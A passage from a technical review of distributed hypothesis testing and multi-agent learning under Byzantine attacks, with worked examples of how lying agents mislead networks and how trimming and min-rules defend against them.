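The alarm in these simulations compares each agent's readings only with its own predictions. Pirani and colleagues describe a detector that also compares an agent's estimate with its neighbours' estimates. It handles disturbances and can work even when every agent is under attack, but it detects only attacks that add a bias to the agents' estimation process. Another method caps the influence of each reading and keeps the error bounded when an attacker falsifies some sensors. It requires the agents to exchange several rounds of messages between steps of the system.

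More recent work also treats detection and communication as separate problems. *Quickest Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Distributed Process Tracking* (2024) studies how to detect an attack on Kalman-consensus filters with as little delay as possible. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) proposes encoding part of the communication between agents as a defence. Encoding can help against an outsider who alters messages in transit, but a dishonest agent can still correctly encode a false estimate.

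## Networks choosing between hypotheses

The sensors in the previous section track numbers that change. In other tasks the state is fixed and is one of a few *hypotheses*, such as that an object is a truck or that it is a bus. Each agent makes a new noisy observation at every step, so an honest team becomes increasingly certain of the right answer. A liar must stop this process or turn it towards a wrong hypothesis to defeat the team. Researchers call this problem distributed hypothesis testing or *social learning*, and use the same models for drones that identify a target and for people who form opinions.

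### Averaging beliefs on a logarithmic scale

Each agent knows its *likelihoods*, *L<sub>i</sub>*(*o* | *θ*), the probability of each observation *o* under each hypothesis *θ*. Under the common *log-linear* rule, it first updates its belief *μ<sub>i</sub>* by Bayes' rule and sends the result, *ψ<sub>i</sub>*, to its neighbours. It then takes a weighted geometric average of the beliefs it has received and its own:

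$$\psi_i(\theta) \propto L_i(o_i \mid \theta)\,\mu_i(\theta), \qquad \mu_i(\theta) \propto \prod_j \psi_j(\theta)^{a_{ij}}$$

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales its beliefs to add up to 1. The weight that agent *i* gives agent *j* is *a<sub>ij</sub>*, and each agent's weights add up to 1. With two hypotheses, this means averaging the logarithms of the odds. If two agents have equal weights, and one holds odds of 16 to 1 for a hypothesis while the other holds odds of 4 to 1 against it, averaging gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour.

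How fast the team learns depends on two properties of each agent. One is the informativeness of its observations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true hypothesis *θ*\* and a false one:

$$D_i = \sum_o L_i(o \mid \theta^*) \ln \frac{L_i(o \mid \theta^*)}{L_i(o \mid \theta)}$$

*D* is the average amount that one observation adds to the log odds for the true hypothesis. Suppose a sensor gives the right answer 80% of the time. A right reading multiplies the odds for the true hypothesis by 4 and a wrong one divides them by 4, so *D* is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or 0.83. For a sensor that is right 90% of the time, *D* is 1.76.

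The other property is the agent's *centrality*, *u<sub>i</sub>*, its evidence's share of the long-run influence on everyone's beliefs. Centralities add up to 1 and satisfy *u<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*, so an agent is central if other central agents give it a lot of weight. Suppose 15 agents form a star, in which one hub exchanges messages with the other 14, and every agent gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. The hub then has a centrality of 15/43, or about 35%, and each other agent has just under 5%.

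If everyone is honest, the log odds for the truth grow by an average of Σ *u<sub>i</sub>D<sub>i</sub>* per step.

### When the liars win

*Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) studies liars that follow the log-linear rule except in the Bayes step, where they replace their true likelihoods with fake ones, *L̂*. They combine their neighbours' beliefs correctly, which helps them blend in. The liars want everyone to settle on the wrong hypothesis, and arbitrary messages might only keep the beliefs from settling.

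The network ends up certain of the false hypothesis *θ* if

$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} u_i D_i \;<\; \sum_{j\ \text{lying}} u_j\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\hat L_j(o \mid \theta)}{\hat L_j(o \mid \theta^*)}\right]$$

The left side is the honest agents' evidence, weighted by centrality. The right side is the liars' average push towards the false hypothesis, also weighted by centrality.

Suppose the honest agents have a total centrality of 0.8 and an average divergence of 0.2, so they contribute 0.16 per step towards the true hypothesis. Liars with a centrality of 0.2 and a push of 1.0 contribute 0.20 towards the false one. The log odds then move towards the false hypothesis by 0.04 per step, and after 100 steps typical odds are about 55 to 1 in its favour. If the liars' push were 0.7, they would contribute only 0.14, and the network would learn the truth at a rate of 0.02 per step.

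Unless the two sides are exactly equal, all agents become certain of the same hypothesis, whether true or false. If it is false, even an honest agent that could have found the answer alone gets it wrong, because it keeps averaging its evidence with beliefs that the liars have distorted.

### Lying without knowing the truth

These liars do not know which hypothesis is true and want the network to choose the wrong one, so they need informative observations of their own to decide which hypothesis to favour in their reports. If a liar's observations have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, its reports favour the same hypothesis on average whichever is true, and they help the network when that hypothesis is the true one.

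In this example, a liar's sensor shows red 80% of the time under hypothesis A and 55% of the time under hypothesis B, and green otherwise. Red is therefore evidence for A and green for B, but the liar counts each red as evidence for B and each green as evidence for A. The table gives the liar's average shift to the log-odds for two choices of how strongly to count each colour.

| Red counts for B by | Green counts for A by | Push towards B when A is true | Push towards A when B is true |
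|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the liars count red and green equally strongly, they help the network when B is true, because red is the more common colour even then. They can avoid this by counting green twice as strongly as red, which they do by pretending that red has a probability of 13.3% under A and 98.4% under B. If the honest agents have the same sensor and a centrality of 0.8, they contribute 0.11 when A is true and 0.13 when B is true. The liars, with a centrality of 0.2, contribute 0.16 and 0.14, so they outweigh the honest agents in both cases.

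This works for any informative sensor. The colours' relative frequencies differ between the hypotheses, so some ratio of strengths always pushes towards the wrong hypothesis, whichever one is true. The liar can then scale up both strengths until it outweighs the honest agents. Ntemos and colleagues prove that even one liar can do this in a network of any size.

The liar in Ntemos and colleagues' model chooses the strengths using the honest agents' total weighted evidence under each hypothesis, which depends on the network and on everyone's sensors. They describe this as the minimum information the liar needs. But a rough upper bound on that evidence would be enough, because the right ratio of strengths depends only on the liar's own sensor, and a liar that has found it can exaggerate more.

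Ntemos and colleagues also design a strategy for liars that know nothing about the network. It maximises the average push over the two hypotheses, while giving every observation a fake probability of at least *ε*. For each hypothesis, the liar assigns only *ε* to each observation that really favours it and divides the rest among the others. With two possible observations, this produces equal strengths, as in the first row of the table. For small enough *ε*, the strategy is certain to work if the observations that favour A occur more than half the time under A and less than half the time under B. The red-and-green sensor does not meet this condition. In simulations of a sensor with the same probabilities, the strategy misled the network under only one hypothesis, while liars that knew the honest agents' totals misled it under both. Liars that chose their fake likelihoods at random failed.

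An earlier paper, *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020), also models liars who start with a guess about which hypothesis is more likely and tailor their fake likelihoods to that guess.

### How much influence the liars need

Most of the simulations used 15 agents, four of them liars, with identical sensors that were right with probability *p* under both hypotheses. The liars used the strategy that needs no knowledge of the network. In this case the deception condition simplifies to

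$$u_{\text{honest}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p} < u_{\text{lying}} \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With *ε* = 0.005, a liar counts each observation as 199-to-1 evidence for the wrong side, while an honest agent with an 80% sensor counts it as 4-to-1 evidence for the right side. The table gives the centrality the liars need according to this formula, along with the simulation results.

| Sensor accuracy | *ε* | Centrality the liars need | Random network | Star with a lying hub |
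|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.005 | 0.21 | Misled | Misled |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.29 | Learned the truth | Misled |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 0.16 | Misled | – |

If all 15 agents had equal influence, the four liars would have a combined centrality of 0.27. In the star network, a lying hub and three other liars have a combined centrality of about 0.49. When Ntemos and colleagues varied the sensors' accuracy and the liars' centrality, the network switched abruptly between choosing the true hypothesis and a false one at the values the theory predicts.

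The last row shows that good sensors give little protection if the liars can exaggerate freely. Under the log-linear rule, only the liars' choice of *ε* limits the exaggeration. A receiver cannot easily impose a limit, because it sees a neighbour's belief but not the likelihoods behind it, and that belief also includes what the neighbour has heard from others.

If an observer sees every agent's beliefs over time and knows the weights, it can subtract what an agent received from what the agent then sent, which leaves the evidence the agent claims to have added. *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed, 2024) presents an algorithm that uses the sequence of beliefs to infer which hypothesis each agent's observations appear to come from, and so locates malicious agents. A malicious agent could report exactly the evidence an honest agent would see if the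 false hypothesis were true. The observer would then know that two groups of agents disagree, but to decide which group is lying it would need something more, such as knowing that most agents are honest.

An omniscient adversary is stronger than any of these liars because it knows the true hypothesis. It needs no informative sensor and never pushes the wrong way by accident. With 80% sensors and the same 199-to-1 limit, it would need a centrality of about 0.14 instead of 0.21. It can also ignore the rule and send its neighbours any belief, as it could under any other weighted average.

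### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, replace averaging with a *min-rule*. Each agent keeps two beliefs. It updates its *local* belief, *π<sub>i</sub>*, by Bayes' rule from its own observations alone, so no neighbour can affect it. Its *actual* belief, *μ<sub>i</sub>*, is the one it acts on and sends to others:

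$$\mu_i(\theta) \propto \min\Big(\pi_i(\theta),\ \min_{j}\, \mu_j(\theta)\Big)$$

Here *j* runs over the agent itself and its neighbours, and the *μ<sub>j</sub>* are their actual beliefs from the previous step. The idea is that if any agent has good evidence against a hypothesis, every agent should drop it.

Suppose A is true, one agent can rule out B and another can rule out C. The first agent's beliefs in A, B and C are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the second's are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Taking the minimum for each hypothesis gives 0.49, 0.02 and 0.02, which rescale to a belief of 0.92 in A. A geometric average of the same beliefs would give 0.71.

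An honest agent with a run of misleading readings can briefly have a low belief in the truth, which the min-rule then spreads, but Mitra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this never drives belief in the truth to zero. Each minimum is at most the agent's local belief, and local beliefs add up to 1, so the minimums add up to at most 1 and rescaling never lowers them. Once the local beliefs in the truth have stopped falling, the lowest actual belief in it cannot fall any further. Meanwhile, the beliefs in false hypotheses keep shrinking.

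Without liars, the min-rule makes every agent's belief in a false hypothesis shrink at least as fast as the best-informed agent's would alone, if information can travel from every agent to every other. Under the log-linear rule, the rate is the centrality-weighted average of all the agents' divergences. In one simulation, only one of five agents had informative observations, with a divergence of 0.087. In the long run, the min-rule divides the belief in the false hypothesis by *e* (about 2.7) roughly every 11 steps, while the log-linear rule needs about 57. With ten agents, only one of them informed, the log-linear rule needs about 115 steps, while the min-rule needs no more than before.

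Mitra and colleagues call this a strict improvement over all existing rates, but the two rates are the same if the agents are equally informative. A faster rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. When all centralities are equal, a log-linear agent's log odds are roughly the network's total evidence divided by the number of agents. The agent therefore nearly always picks the same hypothesis as a computer with all the observations would, but with less confidence.

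### One liar and the minimum

The plain min-rule is even easier to attack than an average, because a lying neighbour only has to report a near-zero belief in the true hypothesis. In the following example, the receiver's own observations do not distinguish between the hypotheses, two neighbours are honest and one lies.

| | Honest neighbour | Honest neighbour | Liar | Own local belief | Plain minimum | Minimum after trimming |
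|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Falsehood | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Resulting belief in the truth | | | | | 0.00005 | 0.91 |

Under the plain rule, the receiver's belief in the truth falls to 1 in 20,000, and the receiver passes this value on to its own neighbours. If the liar reports exactly zero, the receiver's belief stays at zero permanently, because each later minimum includes its own last belief.

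Trimming fixes the rule. For each hypothesis, the agent discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest of its neighbours' beliefs, then takes the minimum of the remaining ones and its local belief. An agent with fewer than 2*f* + 1 neighbours uses only its local belief.

As with the trimmed estimates in the tracking problem, every remaining value falls between two honest ones. A liar therefore cannot push the receiver's minimum for the truth below the smaller of the receiver's own local belief and the lowest honest neighbour's belief. It also cannot keep the minimum for a false hypothesis above the highest honest neighbour's belief. In the example, it can raise that minimum from 0.02 to at most 0.05, which lowers the resulting belief in the truth from 96% to 91%.

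### What the trimmed rule needs and how fast it learns

The guarantee covers *f*-local Byzantine adversaries that know the true hypothesis, the network, every agent's likelihoods, the algorithm and all the messages. Every honest agent still becomes certain of the truth, with probability 1, if the network is strongly (2*f* + 1)-robust with respect to the sources, the same condition that trimming requires in the tracking problem. Here, the sources for a pair of hypotheses are the agents whose observations can distinguish the two, and the network must meet the condition for every pair.

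An agent may be a source for one pair of hypotheses and not for another, so a network with many good sensors can still fail. Mitra and colleagues simulated nine agents and three hypotheses. Three agents could tell the first hypothesis from the other two, and the remaining six could tell the third from the other two. So only three agents could distinguish the first hypothesis from the second, which is the minimum needed to withstand one liar.

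Ntemos and colleagues object that such conditions are strict, since each agent needs many more neighbours than there are liars around it.

Protection also costs speed. With trimming, the guaranteed rate for a false hypothesis is

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} -\frac{\ln \mu_i(\theta)}{t} \;\ge\; \min_{v} D_v$$

where *v* runs over the honest sources that can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. If their divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the plain rule guarantees every agent a rate of 0.9 when nobody lies. The trimmed rule guarantees only 0.1, because the agent may have discarded the better-informed reports as extreme. A source keeps at least its own rate, since its minimum still includes its local belief. The actual rate for other agents may also be higher than the guarantee.

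In the nine-agent simulation, one agent reported false beliefs from step 20 onwards, assigning 0.1 to the true hypothesis and 0.45 to each false one. An honest agent identified the true hypothesis when it used trimming, but not when it used the log-linear rule or an older rule that takes the arithmetic average of beliefs.

This lie is mild, but it works against averaging because the liar reports the same belief at every step. Suppose the honest agents' evidence adds 0.1 to their log odds at each step, and they give the liar a quarter of the weight. Their log odds stop rising when they are 0.4 above the liar's, because the liar then pulls them down by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per step, which cancels the new evidence. Their odds for the truth stay at about 1.5 times the liar's, however many observations they make. The simulation does not test the trimmed rule against a more sophisticated lie, but the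 proof covers every possible lie.

### The earlier defence of Su and Vaidya

Su and Vaidya had already protected log-linear learning against fully informed Byzantine agents in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2016). They assume at most *f* such agents in the whole network. In *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (2019), a shorter paper that first introduced the min-rule, Mitra and colleagues point out that this limit is less general than the f-local one.

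Su and Vaidya's first rule treats each neighbour's belief over *m* hypotheses as a point in *m*-dimensional space. The agent takes (*m* + 1)*f* + 1 points at a time and divides them into *f* + 1 groups whose ranges all share at least one point. Tverberg's theorem guarantees that such a division exists. At most *f* of the points are false, so at least one group is entirely honest, and any shared point lies within the range of the honest beliefs. The agent averages one shared point from each possible selection.

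The method requires a lot of computation. With ten hypotheses, one possible liar and 20 neighbours, an agent must find a suitable point for each of 293,930 selections at every step, and no known method does this quickly in general. The network also needs more links as the list of hypotheses grows, because each honest agent must be able to lose *mf* of its incoming links, ten in this example, as well as those from liars.

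Their second rule avoids both problems by comparing two hypotheses at a time. For each pair, the agent stores the log odds between them. It trims its neighbours' values, averages the rest with its own, and adds the log-likelihood ratio of all its observations so far. Each agent now has to tolerate losing only *f* extra links, however many hypotheses there are. With ten hypotheses, each agent sorts 90 short lists per step.

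Mitra and colleagues raise two objections to this version. It requires an agent to store a number for every ordered pair of hypotheses, or 9,900 numbers for 100 hypotheses, whereas the min-rule needs two lists of 100. The agent also identifies the true hypothesis as the one whose log odds against every other grow to infinity, which is hard to verify in practice.

The second rule has an advantage in principle, because its condition on the network and the observations is the weakest possible for rules that make all honest agents agree. But agreement is not necessary for learning, as Su and Vaidya acknowledge. Suppose three sources send messages but never receive any. Each can find the truth alone, and the trimmed min-rule can spread it to the other agents, but the network does not meet Su and Vaidya's condition because the sources cannot reach agreement with each other.

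Because their first rule reuses all past observations at every step, the belief in a false hypothesis shrinks like *e*<sup>−*Ct*²</sup> after *t* steps when nobody lies, where *C* is a constant. This is eventually much faster than under the min-rule. But an agent that has made 100 observations has counted the first one 100 times. Its confidence grows faster than its evidence, so this rate is a poor guide to how often it will be right.

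### The best any rule could do

Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, measure the probability of error instead. They consider one honest agent choosing between two hypotheses after every agent has made *T* observations, and ask how fast its worst-case error probability can fall under any communication method. The adversary may know the true hypothesis and all the honest observations. Agents sign their messages, so a dishonest agent can invent its own observations but cannot alter or forge another agent's.

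As in the tracking problem, the adversary can confuse the receiver if two explanations fit the same messages: either hypothesis A is true and the agents in a set *F*<sub>A</sub> are lying, or hypothesis B is true and the agents in a set *F*<sub>B</sub> are lying. An agent in either set can send the same messages in both cases, so only agents outside both sets provide evidence that distinguishes A from B. The receiver can therefore lose the evidence of 2*f* agents even though at most *f* are lying.

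The error probability falls roughly like *e*<sup>−*ET*</sup>, where the best possible rate is

$$E = \min_{|F_A|,\,|F_B| \le f} C\big(S(F_A, F_B)\big)$$

*S* is the set of agents outside both sets whose evidence still reaches the receiver, and *C* is their *Chernoff information*, the rate for a computer that receives exactly their observations. If ten agents have equally informative observations, all can communicate with each other, and two may be lying, the receiver can count on the evidence of six agents, including itself. The trimmed min-rule guarantees only the rate of one source. The two rates measure different things, but the comparison suggests that trimming leaves much of the honest agents' evidence unused.

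In sparser networks, it matters where the good sensors are. Mallick and Chebolu give an example in which the receiver and agents *a* and *b* all talk to each other, while *c*, *d* and *e* form a chain that reaches the others only through *a*. One agent may be lying. If it is *a*, it can block everything from the chain, leaving the receiver with only its own evidence and *b*'s. The receiver has an informativeness of 1, and three of the agents have 8. If *b* is one of those three, the best rate is 9. If *b* has only 1 and the three are *c*, *d* and *e*, the best rate is 2, even though the links and the total evidence are the same.

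The receiver always keeps its own evidence, so with the right method, using others' reports never gives it a worse guaranteed rate than working alone. The log-linear rule does not guarantee this.

The method that reaches the best rate is impractical for large teams. Every agent repeatedly forwards its entire signed history, and the receiver compares explanations for every possible set of liars. With 30 agents and up to three liars, it must consider about 4,000 sets for each hypothesis. Mallick and Chebolu leave open whether a method with short messages and fast calculations could achieve the same rate. Their proof also requires the agents' observations to be independent once the true hypothesis is fixed. The min-rule doesn't need this condition and still works when several agents make the same mistake at the same time.

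## Agents that share beliefs while they learn

The hypotheses in the previous section never change, and the agents only have to pick the right one. A team tracking an intruder has a harder job, because the intruder moves, partly in response to what the team does, and the team may also have to learn which actions earn reward. Agents in such a team can exchange beliefs about the current state and *value parameters*, which are the numbers an agent uses to calculate how much reward to expect. A liar can therefore send false beliefs or false value parameters.

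### Learning what a policy is worth

Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, study a team that follows a fixed policy and wants to know its *value*, the average reward per agent that the team can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted by *γ* per step. No agent sees the state. Each gets noisy observations and its own rewards, and knows what its neighbours did. At every step, each agent does the following:

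1. It updates its belief with its latest observation and sends the result to its neighbours.
2. It takes a weighted geometric average of its own belief and theirs, as in the log-linear rule.
3. It acts on this belief and receives a reward.
4. It predicts the next state from the actions it knows and the likely actions of everyone else.
5. It adjusts its value parameters to fit the reward and sends them to its neighbours.
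6. It takes a weighted arithmetic average of its own parameters and theirs.

The update in step 1 is

$$\psi_i(s) \propto L_i(o_i \mid s)^{\beta}\, \eta_i(s)$$

where *η<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's prediction from the step before. The exponent *β* makes up for the averaging in step 2, which dilutes the evidence. With eight agents and equal weights, each observation would count for only an eighth of what it should, and *β* = 8 restores its full weight.

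In step 5, the agent compares its old estimate with a newer one. Suppose it estimated a total of 5, then received a reward of 1 and now estimates 6 from the next step onwards. With *γ* = 0.9, the newer estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The old one was 1.4 too low, so the agent raises its parameters.

In the simulation, eight fixed sensors try to jam a drone on a 10-by-10 grid. Each sensor aims at the cell where it thinks the drone is, earning 1 for a hit and 0.2 for a near miss, and the drone tends to move away from the beams. The sensors' parameters soon became similar, and the sensors' prediction errors were similar to those of a learner trained on everyone's observations.

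### The gap to a central learner

A central computer that received every observation and action could calculate the exact belief *μ*\*. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an agent's own belief *μ<sub>i</sub>* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(\mu^* \,\|\, \mu_i) \le \frac{2\sqrt{K}\,\beta\lambda B + (K-d_{\min})\,\tau}{1-\kappa}$$

*K* is the number of agents, *B* is the largest absolute value of any log-likelihood, and *λ* measures how slowly information spreads through the network. In the second term, which covers actions the agent doesn't know about, *d*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, counting itself, and *τ* bounds the extra error for each further link of distance. *κ* measures how long the state's past affects its present. If every agent hears from every other with equal weights and *β* = *K*, the right side is zero and all agents hold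 the central belief.

A second theorem considers a learner that trains on the exact belief while the agents still act on their own beliefs. The team's average value parameters differ from this learner's by at most a constant times a bound on the belief gap.

That theorem requires the algorithm to shrink the parameters heavily towards zero at every step. In a world with one state and a reward of 1 per step, the state's true value is 10 when *γ* = 0.9. With the shrinkage that the explicit bound requires, the agents' estimates would instead settle at about 0.69. The simulation used shrinkage thousands of times weaker than this, so the proof does not cover its good results.

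### Improving the policy while the state drifts

Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, let the agents improve their policies as well. They use an *actor-critic* method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the policy to earn more. The agents don't need a model of how the state moves, because they gradually discount old evidence:

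$$\psi_i(s) \propto L_i(o_i \mid s)\, \mu_i(s)^{1-\sigma}$$

With *σ* = 0.1, evidence from ten steps ago keeps about 35% of its original weight. Raising *σ* makes the agents react faster to a change but less accurate when nothing changes. After averaging beliefs with its neighbours, each agent treats the most likely state as certain. Zhaikhan and colleagues added this step to make the proofs tractable.

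An earlier version, in Zhaikhan and Sayed's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments Using Social Learning*, had the agents exchange beliefs many times before each learning step. The 2025 algorithm needs only one exchange per step if the state changes slowly. If *ε* sets how often the state changes, the long-run chance that an agent is wrong about it is at most about a constant times *ε* ln(1/*ε*). The factor *ε* ln(1/*ε*) is 0.046 for *ε* = 0.01 and 0.007 for *ε* = 0.001.

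The paper compares the resulting policy with one learned by agents that see the true state. Its proof bounds the gap between the two policies by a finite number, but part of that number stays the same however slowly the state changes. The proof therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that the policies can come arbitrarily close.

The method worked in a test where a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left and each piston detects the ball only when it is directly above or one place away. The agents' estimate was right most of the time, and errors occurred mainly just after the ball moved. When the ball moved less often, learning was closer to that of the fully informed version.

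### Neither analysis allows for a liar

Both analyses assume that every agent follows the algorithm, reports the belief it actually holds, and knows how likely its observations are in every state. Kayaalp and colleagues also assume an accurate model of how the state changes. Zhaikhan and colleagues instead assume that the state changes slowly and that, for any two states, at least one agent can tell them apart. One such agent is enough when every agent is honest, but the sensor networks above needed 2*f* + 1 sources to withstand *f* liars.

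The first proof fails because it relies on *B* to limit what each neighbour's observation can contribute, and a lying neighbour's message has no such limit. As under any log-linear rule, if a single neighbour reports zero belief in the true state, the receiver's belief in that state becomes zero.

A changing state makes the damage less permanent. Suppose the drone is in one of two cells and switches with probability 0.1 per step. After a lie has driven the belief in the correct cell to zero, the next prediction raises it to 0.1, and two correct readings from an 80% sensor raise it to 0.68. With a fixed state, the belief would have stayed at zero, but even with a changing state the liar can lie again at the next step.

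Discounting old evidence does not stop a persistent liar either. Suppose there are two states, the honest agents have sensors that are right 80% of the time, and each gives the liar's reports a quarter of the total weight. If the liar keeps reporting odds of about 12 to 1 against the truth, it cancels the average honest evidence, whatever *σ* is. Slightly stronger lies make the false state look more likely on average, and the agents then treat it as certain. In Zhaikhan and Sayed's earlier version, extra rounds of exchange would make the agents surer of the wrong state.

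The piston test has another weakness. A piston that doesn't detect the ball treats this as no evidence, so it can't contradict a false report that the ball is right above it. Only the two or three pistons that detect the ball can contradict a false report.

In the 2025 algorithm, a liar can also falsify a third kind of message. The agents gather experience with one policy while learning another, so they must reweight each experience by how much likelier the new policy would have been to take the same actions. They calculate this weight by multiplying together one ratio from each agent. If a liar reports a ratio 1,000 times too high, every agent's learning step becomes 1,000 times too large, and if it reports a ratio near zero, learning stops.

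### From a false belief to lost reward

How much a false belief costs depends on what the agent does with it. Let *q*(*s*, *a*) be the fixed value of action *a* in state *s*, and suppose all these values lie within a range of width *R*. An agent with belief *b* expects action *a* to be worth

$$Q_b(a) = \sum_s b(s)\, q(s,a)$$

Let *b* be the correct belief, *b*′ the false one and *d* the total-variation distance between them. Going from *b* to *b*′ moves a probability of *d* from some states to others, which changes the expected value of any one action by at most *Rd*. Now let *a*\* be the best action under *b* and *a*′ the best under *b*′. The agent takes *a*′ and loses

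$$Q_b(a^*) - Q_b(a') = \big[Q_b(a^*) - Q_{b'}(a^*)\big] + \big[Q_{b'}(a^*) - Q_{b'}(a')\big] + \big[Q_{b'}(a') - Q_b(a')\big]$$

The first and last brackets are at most *Rd* each. The middle one is at most zero, because *a*′ is the best action under *b*′. The loss is therefore at most 2*Rd*, which is 6 when *R* = 10 and *d* = 0.3.

The actual loss may be much smaller than this bound. Suppose the drone is in the left or right cell, and aiming at the correct cell is worth 10 while aiming at the wrong one is worth 0. In each row below, the liar lowers the belief that the drone is in the left cell by 0.3.

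| Correct belief in "left" | False belief in "left" | Agent aims | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | Left | 0 |
| 0.79 | 0.49 | Right | 5.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | Right | 3.0 |
| 0.52 | 0.22 | Right | 0.4 |

An adversary that knows the policy also knows that the aim switches at a belief of 0.5. It can wait until the correct belief is just under 0.8, where the same lie does nearly the maximum damage, or until the belief is close to 0.5, where a tiny shift is enough to change the action. A lie near 0.5 does little damage each time but is harder to notice.

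A tiny shift in belief can cause a large loss if the agent treats the most likely state as certain, as the 2025 algorithm does. Suppose a car waits at a junction. Waiting is worth 0, and going is worth 1 if the road is clear and −9 if another car is coming. If the correct probability of a car is 0.51 and a liar lowers it to 0.49, the agent concludes that the road is clear and goes, at an expected loss of 4.1. An agent that weighed both possibilities would still wait. The bound of 0.4 for *d* = 0.02 doesn't apply because the agent isn't choosing the best action for its belief.

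The bound covers only one decision, because the fixed action values are based on the agent acting well afterwards. An adversary that keeps lying causes further losses at later steps, which the bound does not include.

The same calculation applies to the honest gap in Kayaalp and colleagues' first theorem. An average divergence of *J* implies an average distance *d* of at most √(1 − *e*<sup>−*J*</sup>), so *J* must be below about 0.094 to guarantee *d* ≤ 0.3. For the eight jamming sensors, if each observation is one of the 100 cells, this requires *λ* below about 0.0005, which means an almost fully connected network. The theorem bounds the gap, but in sparser networks the bound is too loose to imply anything about reward.

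### False value parameters

Attacks on trained policies do harm only while the false messages continue. An adversary that sends false value parameters during training can change what the agents learn, and this damage remains after the adversary has gone.

In *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021) study agents that each keep a table of the expected cost of every action in every state. A central controller chooses the actions. Every agent sees the true state and the action, but only its own cost. To minimise their average cost, the agents repeatedly move their tables towards their neighbours'. As with other untrimmed averaging, a single agent that never changes its table pulls all the other tables to its own.

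An adversary can also follow the algorithm exactly but lie about its costs. Suppose nine honest agents each have a cost of 1 for route A and 2 for route B. A tenth claims costs of 12 for A and 2 for B. The average is then 2.1 for A and 2.0 for B, so the team picks B. The other agents can't refute the claim, because the tenth agent could really have those costs. Xie and colleagues prove that any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when every agent is honest is vulnerable to this attack.

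To defend against false values, each agent trims what it receives, discarding for each entry in its table up to *F* neighbours' values above its own and up to *F* below. The adversaries are *F*-local and may know the network and everyone's private information. The honest agents' tables still end up within Δ of the optimum for their average cost, where Δ is the largest difference between any two honest agents' own optimal tables. If all the honest agents have the same costs, Δ is zero.

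Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. If honest agents' costs differ by up to 0.1 per step and *γ* = 0.9, Δ can be as large as 1. The agents are sure to learn the best policy only if the expected costs of different actions are at least 2 apart, which is 20 times the largest per-step difference between the agents' costs.

### Trimming predictions instead of parameters

A table of values becomes impractical when there are many states, so agents often calculate the values from a shorter list of parameters. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that trimming each parameter separately leaves agents vulnerable to attack, because small errors in many parameters can add up.

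Suppose the predicted value of the current state is the sum of two parameters. Three honest neighbours send (0, 10), (10, 0) and (5, 5), which all predict 10, and a liar sends (10, 10). If the receiver drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter and averages the rest, it gets (7.5, 7.5), which predicts 15. In Figura and colleagues' method, the receiver first computes each neighbour's prediction for the current state, then trims the predictions instead of the parameters. The predictions are 10, 10, 10 and 20, so the trimmed average is 10. However many parameters the liar sends, they affect the update only through the one prediction computed from them.

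The guarantee allows at most *H* Byzantine neighbours per honest agent and requires a (2*H* + 1)-robust network. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside it. Five agents that all communicate with each other form a 3-robust network, which is enough for *H* = 1. With linear value functions, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common bounded value, and their policies end up near a local optimum. The guarantee also assumes that the adversaries' behaviour eventually stabilises.

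Every agent must see the full state and everyone's actions during training. The optimum here is the best the honest agents can do while the adversaries keep acting in the same environment, which may be much worse than what the honest agents could achieve without adversaries.

### Why no method can find the honest average

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues) proves that the agents can't always calculate the average value for the honest agents exactly, even if only one agent is Byzantine and every agent can see the state and communicate with all the others.

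Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The honest agents' average reward is 3 if agent 1 is Byzantine and 2 if agent 4 is. If the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm faithfully, agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases and must reach the same answer, so they are wrong in at least one case.

The Byzantine agent in this proof does no harm. The proof shows that the messages aren't enough to determine whose rewards to leave out. The invented costs in Xie and colleagues' attack are a different problem.

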